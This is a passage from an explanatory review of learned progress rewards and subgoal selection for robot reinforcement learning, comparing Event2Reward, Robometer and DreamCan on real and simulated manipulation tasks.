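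The combined model was still unreliable at detecting setbacks. In held-out attempts where the agent lost progress and did not recover it, the model scored later moments below the reference only 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the model trained on time labels alone. *PF-RL* (2026) describes a similar check of another progress model on hand-labelled segments from four real-robot tasks. On every task, the median signal was highest when the robot made progress, lower when it stalled and lowest when it lost progress, although some segments where it made progress received negative values.

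### Results on real robots and the human work behind them

The full version of Event2Reward uses a newer vision-language model and about 20,000 hours of demonstrations and human videos. Nie and colleagues compared it with Robometer on six tasks with real robot arms. Both models first trained on the same five clean successes and five flawed attempts per task. The robots then practised for 30 minutes, with three runs per task and 20 test attempts per run.

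| Reward | Three precise insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

This comparison is between two complete systems with different underlying models, data and labels, so it can't show how much the relations contributed. Nie and colleagues also used Robometer's score as a potential, whereas Robometer's own robot experiment added it directly to the reward.

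In simulation, Event2Reward had the highest success rate on all four groups of ten tasks, but a learned progress score did not always help. On two of them, Robometer had a lower success rate than the success reward alone, including 56% against 66% on one group.

A person needed only about one minute per task to mark the events in the five flawed attempts, but people had already done much more work. Nie and colleagues had someone inspect nearly 100,000 recordings and had people independently annotate each of the 72,592 they kept, alongside annotations from a vision-language model. At 12 seconds per recording, the annotation alone would take about 240 hours. The insertion robots also had 20 demonstrations per task and ten human-assisted attempts at the start of each run. An operator judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

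It isn't clear how much the large annotated collection helped. In a test on ten simulated tasks, skipping training on this collection lowered the average success rate during practice by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 2.5. Both versions still trained on relations from the target tasks. The small set of task-specific labels may have mattered more than the large general set, but no experiment compares the two directly.

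### From rewards to subgoals

Robometer and Event2Reward supply rewards that can signal a robot's progress, but they don't select where it should go next. In principle, their scores could rank visited states as HuGE's goal selector does, although a score that follows elapsed time would favour states from late in an attempt, even if the attempt failed.

Several methods pair a progress model with subgoals from another source. In one two-stage task, a vision-language model split the instruction into putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, and Robometer's success head determined when to move on. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 70%. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026), a language model lists the subgoals and a vision-language model estimates progress through them to produce a reward. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) turns a few labelled images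 of subgoals into a dense reward.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, use a progress model to choose the subgoals themselves. Their system, DreamCan, picks frames from demonstration videos and trains a video generator to produce similar subgoal images in new scenes. A separate policy then moves the robot towards those images. For most tasks, an adapted version of Robometer supplies the progress score $U$. A second network estimates reachability as $R(s,s')=\mathbb E[\gamma^{\tau}]$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $s'$. Like the score that Patil and colleagues used, it counts journeys that never arrive as zero. From a video that starts at $s_0$, DreamCan chooses the frames $s_1,\dots,s_K$ that minimise

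$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[-w_r\log R(s_{k-1},s_k)+w_s\,\Omega_k\right]-w_g\,U(s_K).$$

The term $\Omega_k$ discourages uneven spacing, and the three weights $w$ set the balance between the terms. The progress score appears only for the last chosen frame, because the gains between successive subgoals add up to the total. Reachability and spacing therefore determine where the earlier subgoals go. If every journey is certain to succeed, $-\log R$ is proportional to the number of steps, so its values for two short journeys add up to its value for one long journey through the same point. This is probably why the method needs a spacing term.

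Reachability also lets DreamCan skip mistakes in a demonstration. In one video, the robot grasps a nut at step 101, drops it at step 107 and grasps it again at step 208. The two grasps look nearly the same, and the network gives a reachability of 0.80 between them, whereas a score based on elapsed time alone would be 0.004.

On ten long simulated tasks, DreamCan succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for evenly spaced subgoals. Success fell to 74.2% without the progress score, 78.0% without reachability and 83.8% without the spacing term. As in MENTOR, direction and reachability worked much better together than either did alone. In real-robot tests with 20 attempts per task for each method, DreamCan succeeded in 40% of attempts at folding a box, 65% at packing one and 55% at arranging cubes in a line. With evenly spaced subgoals, the success rates were 10%, 20% and 25%.

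DreamCan learns its subgoals from videos of the task being completed. People recorded 100 demonstrations of box folding and 550 of packing for it, but they did not compare states or subgoals. HuGE and MENTOR, by contrast, can choose subgoals before anyone has recorded a finished attempt.
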